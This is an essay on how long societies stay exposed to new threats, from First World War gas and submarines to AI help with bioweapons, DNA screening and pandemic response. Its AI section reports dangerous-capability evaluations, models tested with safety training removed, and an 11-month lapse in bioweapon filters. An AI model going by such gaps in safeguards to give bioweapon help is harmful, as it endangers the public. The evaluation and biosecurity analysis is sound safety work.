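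A US Navy memorandum of January 1918 allows a closer comparison (Pringle 1918, in *Captain Joel R. Poinsett Pringle, Chief of Staff, Destroyer Flotillas*). On three ocean routes in the last four months of 1917, 3,003 British ships sailed in convoy and 302 sailed alone. Submarines sank 0.7 per cent of the ships in convoy and 7 per cent of those sailing alone, or about 21 ships from each group. Ships were not assigned to the groups at random, and those sailing alone may have differed in speed or route, but a tenfold difference in loss rates is hard to explain that way. Over five months, submarines still sank 59 ships in convoy, as well as 13 that had not yet met their escort, 17 within three days of the convoy's dispersal, and 10 that had fallen behind.

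The lag was nearly 27 months if measured from Germany's first submarine campaign, in February 1915, but less than three months if measured from the all-out campaign of February 1917. Both measures are defensible. The case for the later date is that British and other shipyards built merchant ships about as fast as the war destroyed them until September 1915, and that protests from neutral countries, above all the United States, led Germany to call off both the first campaign and a second one in 1916.

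Sonar, which locates a submerged submarine by bouncing sound off it, took far longer. First World War research on it succeeded but produced no working systems for the fleet before the war ended, according to Acoustics Today's *History of Underwater Sound* (2016). The Royal Navy had sonar by 1938 but trusted it too much. The museum Eden Camp recounts that the naval staff thought sonar had largely overcome the submarine threat, and debated whether a new war would require convoys, the older form of protection. In practice sonar reached only about 1,400 metres, and operators usually could not tell a submarine from a whale.

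Although Britain organised convoys as soon as war came in September 1939, it lost almost as much merchant tonnage to submarines each month in the Second World War as in the First. Gregory's (1994) totals work out at roughly 218,000 tons a month in the First and 210,000 in the Second. The average number of ships lost each month fell from 95 to 40, but the ships were larger. Convoys may still have prevented a much larger loss, because Germany had more and better submarines by then, but their effect can't be determined from these figures.

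Not everyone remembered the lesson. An official US naval history, *Ocean Convoys*, states that both wars proved that convoys combined with evasive routing were the first defence of merchant shipping. The United States nevertheless ran no regular convoys along its east coast until May 1942, four months after German submarines began sinking ships there. In March 1943, mid-Atlantic convoys were still short of long-range aircraft and escorts. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only a handful of 500 planned escort ships were in service.

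### Protection that came first

In February 1935, twenty years after German airships first bombed Britain in January 1915, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft in flight. Measured from that first bombing, radar is one of the slowest protections in the table, but it was ready before the air raids that could have decided a war, which came in the summer of 1940. Britain had a working chain of some twenty coastal stations about four and a half years after the demonstration, ten months before the Battle of Britain.

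Besides the stations, the protection included observers who tracked the aircraft once they had crossed the coast, and control rooms that combined the reports and told fighter squadrons where to go. Without that warning, the air force would have had to keep fighters constantly in the air, and it didn't have enough of them.

The chain was much less useful at night, because it could not guide a pilot close enough to see a bomber in the dark. From September 1940 the German air force bombed mainly at night, and by May 1941 it had killed more than 40,000 civilians. Radar was in time to prevent defeat. But radar sets carried by fighters, used with stations that could track aircraft inland, became effective only in the last months of the campaign, too late for many people in the cities.

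Smallpox vaccination had a far longer lead over the weapon. Edward Jenner gave the first well-known vaccination in 1796, about 150 years before the Soviet Union began to develop smallpox as a weapon. For most of the Soviet programme's early years, routine vaccination in many countries would have limited the harm from an attack. But vaccination also eliminated the natural disease. The last natural case occurred in 1977, governments stopped vaccinating, and population immunity began to decline while the weapons programme continued.

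After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its entire population. Most of it is in storage. Routine vaccination once protected people in advance, but now they would have to be vaccinated after an outbreak began, so the time needed to distribute the vaccine matters again. An exposure window can therefore open long after protection was first in place, because a country stops paying for protection it no longer seems to need.

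### Worms and patches

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It disabled an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it and circulated fixes within days. By the end of the year, the US government had funded a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents.

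Routine protection took fifteen years to arrive. Microsoft began releasing security fixes monthly in October 2003, after a series of damaging worms. One of them, Slammer, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes in January of that year, using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts two months after Microsoft had issued the fix. In both cases the protection existed before the attack, and organizations were exposed only because they had not yet deployed it. The army had the opposite problem in the first month of gas warfare, when it could reach every soldier but had no good protection to give them.

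### What made the lag short

The quickest responses came when the attack was impossible to overlook, the first countermeasure was simple, and somebody had the authority to make people use it. Soldiers could not miss a gas attack, chemists soon identified the gas, and an army could order every soldier to carry a mask and practise putting it on. French villagers faced the same gas, and the same masks existed, but no one was responsible for equipping and training the villagers.

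Central command can also prolong a lag. The Admiralty's authority allowed it to put most British shipping into convoys within months, but also allowed its mistaken opinion to keep ships out of convoys for two years. Patching required millions of owners to act individually, which limited the damage from any one mistake but also meant that no single decision could complete the process.

Simplicity helped less than one might expect, and even complex protection could arrive in time if people acted on a warning. Convoys required no invention, and the delay was almost entirely in deciding to use them. Radar was far more complicated, but Britain had it in time because the government expected a severe attack and started building before it came.

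Their expectations were often wrong. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the bomber would always get through, and a few years later the navy believed that sonar had almost defeated the submarine. An article in War on the Rocks notes that attempts to forecast changes in the offense-defense balance have often failed. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that states imagine an advantage for the attacker more often than they face one. Baldwin's pessimism was still useful, because it helped make the case for air defence.

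In each wartime case, attackers also moved to whatever remained exposed. After masks protected the lungs, they used a gas that burned the skin. Convoys protected ships at sea, so in early 1918 German submarines moved to coastal waters, where the convoys broke up. Bombers switched to night raids once radar helped defend against daytime ones. The last column of the table in effect lists the next targets, and a date for "wide protection" only marks protection against the attacks people had already seen.

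### Nuclear missiles

Protection against nuclear missiles has still not caught up with the threat. The Soviet Union first flew a missile of intercontinental range in August 1957. Less than five years later, in July 1962, an American interceptor passed close enough to a dummy warhead to count as a success, but no country has since built a defence that could protect its population against a large attack.

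Protection against nuclear missiles has lagged partly because the required standard is so high. If an air defence shoots down a tenth of the bombers in every raid, an attacker who cannot replace them has only 35 per cent of the original force after ten raids, so a modest success rate can defeat a bombing campaign. Nuclear missiles do their damage in a single attack, so a large attack would still be catastrophic even if the defence stopped nine in ten.

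Cost also favours the attacker, who can usually add warheads and decoys for less than the defender pays to intercept them. A defender who spends more may therefore only provoke the other side to build more. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The United States opened its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months. Since 2004 it has installed a few dozen interceptors, meant for a small attack by a country such as North Korea, while Russia deploys well over a thousand long-range warheads.

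Measures other than interception reduced the risk of nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to deterrence, since any state that attacked could expect retaliation. It also cites control of uranium, which allowed the states that held it to enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons. In terms of the exposure window, deterrence reduces the intent to attack, and control of materials delays access. Neither protects a city if an attack comes.

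Deterrence works only if the attacker can be identified and has something to lose, and control of materials works only if the technology needs a scarce ingredient whose production is hard to hide. Other technologies may not meet these conditions. Agreements in 1899 and 1907 banned poison in war without any such control over materials, and an ordinary chemical industry could supply the gas. After 1925 most countries joined another ban but kept stockpiling, as Speaker notes, in case another country broke it.

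Deterrence also came close to failing, most famously in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The period before deterrence takes hold is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

Scholars often count nuclear weapons as favouring defence, as Fearon (2013) does in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*. They usually measure the balance by how easy it is to conquer territory, and almost nobody would try to conquer a country that could answer with nuclear weapons. This measure can therefore show an advantage for defence even when every large city in the world could be destroyed, so it is the wrong one for assessing catastrophic risk.

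### Has the balance ever shifted much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom shift the balance between attack and defense. From 1400 to 2013, the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously but showed almost no long-run trend, although weapons went from swords to airstrikes. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok argues that anyone who expects AI to shift the balance has to explain why these earlier technologies did not.

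His tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it has conquered, and a hacker needs secure computers, so a technology that helps with only one of these tasks changes less than it seems to. He adds in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* that people spend more on protection when a new weapon puts more at risk. Long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, which led to armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

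Much of the table fits this account. Masks, convoys and radar all arrived because the threatened side had a great deal to lose and spent accordingly. But war deaths are a poor measure of whether attack or defence has the advantage, as Ben Stewart objected in a reply to Tabarrok. Trenches gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, which was one of the deadliest wars in history because neither side could win quickly. The death rate also depends on how many countries fight and how long they are willing to fight. It can stay stable while the advantage swings widely between attack and defence, and NDU Press (2021) describes a history of such constant shifts.

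Even taken at face value, the graph is less reassuring than it looks. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, observes that its logarithmic scale hides the size of the swings, and that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in each century since have. At today's population, that rate would mean about eight million deaths. A commenter on O'Keefe's essay suggested, less alarmingly, that earlier wars were just as destructive for the countries involved, and that modern ones involved more of the world at once. That seems partly right, but when more of the world is at war at once, fewer undamaged places are left to support recovery.

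O'Keefe's more important point is that an attacker needs only a temporary advantage. Stronger neighbours have conquered or destroyed many peoples, and the later return to a normal balance didn't help the victims. An average over six centuries counts their destruction as just one bad year. Tabarrok is right that the long run matters most when a society can recover from a harm, but when it can't, how long it is exposed matters more than where the balance eventually settles.

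The graph also could not contain an unrecoverable event, because nobody would have been left to draw it. The writer Gwern Branwen, also replying to Tabarrok, applied this to nuclear weapons. Full-scale nuclear war is missing from the data, but only a handful of governments have ever been able to start one, and only for a few decades. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of use had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 44 per cent probability of going 81 years without it.

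The claim that attackers must also defend themselves is weaker for small groups than for states, and nearly all the threats in the table came from states. The German army had to protect its own soldiers from gas, and German leaders had their own cities to lose. As Wei Dai pointed out to Tabarrok, somebody who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. David Manheim went further, arguing that if this mutual vulnerability explains past stability, it is a reason to worry more about biological weapons, where it may be absent. In the table, only the 1988 worm was the work of one person. Its author, Morris, had no army or territory to defend, and regular patching took fifteen years to become routine.

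## How close is AI to enabling a biological catastrophe?

Somebody who wants to start an epidemic, and has no army or territory to defend, still has to be able to make and release a dangerous pathogen, which few people can do. AI might teach the skills to people who lack them, or help skilled teams produce something worse than any known disease. Researchers have looked for signs of both, using written tests, exercises for experts and a trial in which novices worked in a laboratory. So far, AI models have looked most dangerous in the written tests and least dangerous in the laboratory.

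### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find through a web search. Experts averaged 22.1 per cent.

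Language models passed that mark some time ago. TakeOverBench lists a score of 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and Anthropic reports between 55 and 59 per cent for three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The differences among those three mean little, since Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 on an updated version of the test and lower on the old one.

Anthropic also uses two longer exercises in which the model must plan a complex virology task from beginning to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The company plans to drop another of its automated tests because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in biology.

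### What the companies have concluded

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) places the model at the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns known weapons, but not at the higher one, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic places the model at the lower threshold and applies the safeguards as a precaution. The company wrote of Mythos 5.1, which differs only modestly from Opus 5.5, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold.

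OpenAI reached a similar position on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. It rated the model High in biology and chemistry, but not Critical.

Anthropic bases its judgement about the higher threshold largely on exercises with people. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had its safety training removed, and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. A 4 means the model provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model that rating.

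In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using AI. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in plant disease.

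That result is hard to reconcile with the view that the model can't replace specialists. Anthropic responds that the model rarely produced original ideas, built on weak questions instead of challenging them, and presented overly optimistic plans until somebody objected. Users who knew the subject caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This suggests the model would help novices less than experts, although Anthropic suspects these faults were worse in the version used in the exercises than in the released model.

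Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise. The submitted plans were still mostly unworkable, and none scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing them without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. By this rough measure, the time saved had nearly doubled.

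Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, agrees with the judgement but doubts that the method would detect a sudden advance before it happened. He also wants to know what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is to the threshold itself. He argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic made it harder to cross when it reworded its policy. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help attackers develop new weapons, but now it has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 under the new wording, it said that whether the model crossed the threshold was much less clear than for earlier models, and that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

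Anthropic has acted more cautiously than its verdicts require. It placed extra restrictions on sensitive biological research in Mythos 5 and later models, including Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos. The formal threshold therefore affects who has access today less than it affects whether outsiders can tell how dangerous the models have become.

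### A trial with 153 novices

The most realistic evidence comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups: 77 used AI models as well as the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

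Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group did so, and five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Across all participants, no single task showed a statistically significant difference either, though the AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five.

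With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the observed success rates, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

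The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, and the trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

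The models of mid-2025 already outscored experts on written biology tests, but they didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. A further rise in written scores, such as the ten points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1, is therefore probably weak evidence that novices would succeed with the models of late 2026.

The participants' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI lost some confidence in the models, while the group without it became surer that AI would have helped.

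But the trial can't show that newer models would also fail to help. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and every company involved has since released much stronger models. Some of the models' help failed because of mistakes that later models make less often. People have also had more practice using AI now, while in the trial 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

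The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Participants received a working laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than the 156 hours the participants had. And because all the participants were novices, the trial didn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, which is closer to what the companies' higher thresholds concern.

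### Specialised design models

Biologists also use AI design tools, which learn mainly from biological data instead of ordinary text. These tools predict the structure or behaviour of molecules, or propose new ones. The most famous is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Experts who have reviewed the risks usually expect chatbots to increase the number of people who could do harm, and design tools to increase how much harm already skilled people could do.

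An article in Stuff (2024) considered design tools a more genuine concern than chatbots. It argued that chatbots rely on existing data and are unlikely to come up with anything new, while any AI that is really useful for science is likely to have dangerous uses too. The second point is hard to dispute, but it applies to a very wide range of research, and the people best able to misuse a design tool need it least.

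The division between chatbots and design tools has become less clear since then. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an unpublished exercise in designing biological sequences that 57 human specialists had also attempted, and concluded that the model matched the best of them. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but far from sufficient for designing something dangerous. The model also showed little originality in open-ended research. Even so, a general-purpose model can now do some work that used to require both a specialised tool and someone trained to use it.

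### From a test result to a probability

If a later trial did find that AI helped many more people to make a virus, we would still need to estimate how much more likely an epidemic would become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this with a simple model of individuals and very small groups that deliberately start an epidemic. The model excludes states and larger organisations. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial with novices.

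For each level of scientific training, the model multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

*annual probability = people able to attack × share who try each year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic*

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out a biological attack without further help from AI, but that very few of them would try. Each year, about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try, and about 0.03 in a million people with bachelor's degrees in science. An attack would have about a 20 per cent chance of growing into an epidemic. Together, these estimates imply a 0.15 per cent chance each year of an epidemic caused by an attack.

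In the model, AI then crosses two thresholds. The first is crossed if a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus of a stated complexity by ten percentage points. The second is crossed if a panel of experts judges that AI could help produce a satisfactory plan of attack. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000. The annual probability would rise only about sevenfold, to 1.0 per cent, because most of the additional people have less training and are assumed to be less likely to try.

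Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The table shows the medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, and the cut that would return each median to its starting value.

| Estimate | Without the AI capability | With it, and no new protection | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 85% |
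| Annual probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 83% |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 86% |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 75% |

The expected deaths are averages. In most years such an attack would kill nobody, but in a rare year it might kill millions. An annual risk of 0.15 per cent means a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one epidemic over a decade, and an annual risk of 1.0 per cent means a chance of nearly 10 per cent. If AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000.

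The ranges are so wide that they overlap. The top of Righetti's range without the AI capability, 1.4 per cent, is higher than his median with it. Much of the evidence is expert opinion. The review can show that other informed people hold similar opinions, but not that those opinions are right.

The trial of mid-2025 models fell far short of meeting the first condition, so 1.0 per cent is not an estimate of today's risk either. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on the main measure. The pooled analysis of the three central tasks suggested a 1.3-fold improvement, with an upper limit of 2.35. If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.3 and changed nothing else, Righetti's starting probability of 0.15 per cent would rise to about 0.20 per cent, or to 0.35 per cent at the upper limit.

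A future trial with simplified tasks could appear to meet the threshold while showing much less relative uplift than Righetti assumes. Righetti assumes that about 1 per cent of science graduates could make the virus without AI, so a gain of ten percentage points is an elevenfold increase. In the completed trial, which used easier tasks, 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, so the same gain would be only a 2.5-fold increase.

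### How much protection would be enough?

To bring the annual probability from 1.0 per cent back to 0.15 per cent, protection would have to prevent about 85 per cent of the epidemics that would otherwise occur. This percentage varies less than the probabilities used to calculate it. Comparing the low ends of Righetti's two ranges gives 87 per cent, and comparing the high ends gives 89 per cent. For the reviewers' ranges, the results are 90 and 70 per cent. People who disagree greatly about the danger may therefore roughly agree on how much extra protection would be needed.

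Safeguards on AI models can remove only the risk that AI adds, so they would have to work perfectly to bring the probability back to 0.15 per cent on their own. If they removed nine-tenths of the added risk, the probability would be 0.235 per cent. Other protection, such as faster detection or vaccines, would then have to prevent 36 per cent of the remaining epidemics to bring it down to 0.15 per cent. Without any safeguards on AI, two independent protections could achieve the same result if each prevented about 61 per cent of epidemics.

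Removing nine-tenths of the added risk would require safeguards that never lapse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months the filters had not covered contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models. Contractors are probably not the most likely attackers, but the gap was long, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk after finding it.

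Righetti's baseline already includes about 2,000 expected deaths a year, so returning to it wouldn't make society safe, and a government might reasonably want protection that prevents more than 85 per cent.

### Why have there been so few attacks?

Some experts think all of this is speculative; Righetti cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) as an example. The trial with novices is the sceptics' best evidence, since it suggests that practical skill is hard to get from a chatbot. But nine of the 153 novices completed the central tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI. The need for practical skill stops most people but not everyone, and it is still unclear how much that proportion will change as models improve.

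Sceptics can also point out that biological terrorism has been very rare, even though Righetti estimates that tens of thousands of people can already make a dangerous virus. If people with this ability almost never want to use it for terrorism, giving it to more people may change little.

Righetti already assumes that intent is extremely scarce, though. The model's starting estimate implies about one attack every 130 years, and most attacks would fail to cause an epidemic. Crossing the AI thresholds would raise the rate to about one attack every 20 years. If the annual probability of such an epidemic had been 0.15 per cent for the past 25 years, the chance of seeing none would have been 96 per cent. At 1.0 per cent, it would still have been 78 per cent. We should therefore expect to have seen no such epidemic at either level, so its absence doesn't show which level is closer to the truth.

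The disagreement is about why attacks have been rare. One explanation is that the people who could attack don't want to, in which case AI makes little difference until it has enormously enlarged the pool of capable people. The other is that the people who want to attack can't, which would make AI that teaches them dangerous even though they are few. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has good data on how much each contributes. Intent may also depend on ability, because someone who would never attempt a hopeless attack might attempt one that looked feasible. Righetti's model allows for this by doubling the rate at which science graduates attempt attacks once AI has crossed the thresholds.

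Records of how people use AI might eventually help measure intent, but the first ones are ambiguous. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among the activities it had disrupted. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Much legitimate research on disease could also support weapons development, so the cases don't establish that anyone intended harm. But they involve trained scientists, who were not included in the trial with novices and who, according to Righetti's model, are the most likely to try to cause harm.

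## How quickly could society detect and stop an engineered pandemic?

If somebody released an engineered virus, the number of deaths would depend on how soon others noticed it and what they could do before a vaccine arrived. The virus would spread between people in the same ways as a natural one, so most of the protections would be the same. COVID-19 provides the best evidence of how quickly they can be deployed.

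### Does biology favour the attacker?

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders and concludes that the attacker has a distinct advantage. According to Turner's summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of the five favour the attacker: the speed at which pathogens spread, the low cost of an attack, the number of possible threats, and the attacker's tolerance for failure. Only access to tools and knowledge favours the defender.

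Speed is probably the most important of the four. Once a pathogen is loose, it multiplies without further help, while people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts can sometimes stop an epidemic without one. Health workers ended the 2003 SARS outbreak this way after about 8,000 known cases, largely because people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. People with COVID-19 often did, and the same methods failed in most countries.

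An attack also costs far less than billions of vaccine doses or the stockpiles and response teams that must be kept ready every year. But this comparison omits what each side stands to gain or lose, which Slayton argued any measure of the balance between attack and defence must include. COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars, so a defence costing billions could be well worth the money, and it would also help against natural diseases. The main difficulty is political, because governments must keep paying through years without a pandemic.

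Attackers gain less from the number of possible pathogens than it seems. An attacker needs only one, while defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens and any that somebody might engineer. But most known pathogens don't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic. The problem also applies mainly to vaccines and drugs, which usually work against one disease or a few related ones, whereas a good mask filters the air regardless of which pathogen is in it.

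The argument about tolerance for failure is that attackers can try again after a failed experiment, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic. History gives some support to the first claim. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease, failed, and remained free to attack the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The second claim is too pessimistic, because defenders have several chances to stop an outbreak, and Righetti's figures imply that a few imperfect protections could together be enough.

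Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge because governments, universities and drug companies have more money and can work openly. Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads expertise, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI may further favour attackers in biology. The advantage was never large against a state programme such as the Soviet one. Several rich countries also weakened it in 2025 by sharply cutting their spending on health research.

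### Screening orders for DNA

The earliest chance to stop an attack comes before anyone has made a pathogen. Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies, and for more than two decades many of these companies have checked orders against lists of known pathogens and toxins. Some also check who the customer is. This screening was voluntary in the United States.

On 5 November 2026 the US government made synthetic DNA screening a condition for the researchers it funds. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, until about October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is responsible for much of the work but has not received funding to match.

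The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover researchers and companies without federal funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has designed a workable system and that Congress could extend it to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill to regulate the security of DNA synthesis, went to a committee in January 2026.

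The bill has sponsors from both parties, and industry has not been the main obstacle. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites a June open letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others supported mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds support among the companies that would have to do the screening, but lists gridlock in Congress among the challenges. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening further without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

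Even advocates of screening expect wide coverage to take several more years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) describes the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. By then, more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous orders in realistic tests. These goals are based on the share of companies, not orders, so if the largest suppliers adopt screening first, most orders could be screened well before 80 per cent of companies take part.

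Order-screening software also needs regular updates. A 2025 study found gaps in it, and developers had patched four of the tools by June 2026 (Horvitz, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*).

### Finding an outbreak early

Days matter after a release because infections multiply. If they double every *T* days, finding an outbreak *d* days sooner reduces the number of infections at that point as follows:

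*infections if found early = infections if found late ÷ 2^(d/T)*

Suppose infections double every 5 days and a better system finds the outbreak 20 days earlier. That is four doublings, so there would be one sixteenth as many infections at detection. Health workers might face 1,000 infections instead of 16,000, for example, and might still be able to trace most contacts. But the benefit disappears if officials spend the 20 days deciding what to do, because infections will have reached 16,000 by then.

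Doctors usually discover a new disease when they see several patients with the same unexplained illness. That can be far too late if people spread it for weeks before they feel ill. Many countries also test sewage, but mostly for particular germs such as poliovirus and the virus that causes COVID-19, and these tests will usually miss an unfamiliar germ.

Metagenomic sequencing can find unfamiliar pathogens. A laboratory reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software looks for sequences that are suspicious or becoming more common. A new pathogen may account for a minute share of the material in sewage, so the main weakness of this method is that it requires a lot of sequencing. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) estimated what the United States would need to detect a silently spreading airborne pathogen. Their example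 system reads 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft sewage at ten major international airports, and 16 million longer fragments a day from nasal samples from 10,000 volunteers.

A few projects already sequence sewage in this way, but current detection often falls short even for diseases that doctors and laboratories know how to look for. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) lists limited early detection among the persistent problems in the outbreaks of 2025, which included mpox, bird flu, Ebola and Marburg. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense was still urging the United States to invest in surveillance that combines human, animal, plant and environmental data, so the remaining lag is at least the time needed to fund and build such a system.

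### Vaccines and treatments

The world developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease. The table shows the number of days since 11 January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Step | Date | Days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
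| Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech begin large trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| Half the world's people have had at least one dose | Early November 2021 | About 660 |

The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine was first authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. Russia and China had authorised some vaccines earlier, before large trials were complete. It took roughly another 334 days after the Pfizer-BioNTech authorisation for vaccines of all kinds to reach half the world's population, and even then fewer than one person in twenty in low-income countries had received a dose. Deployment therefore took at least as long as design and testing, and much longer in the poorest countries.

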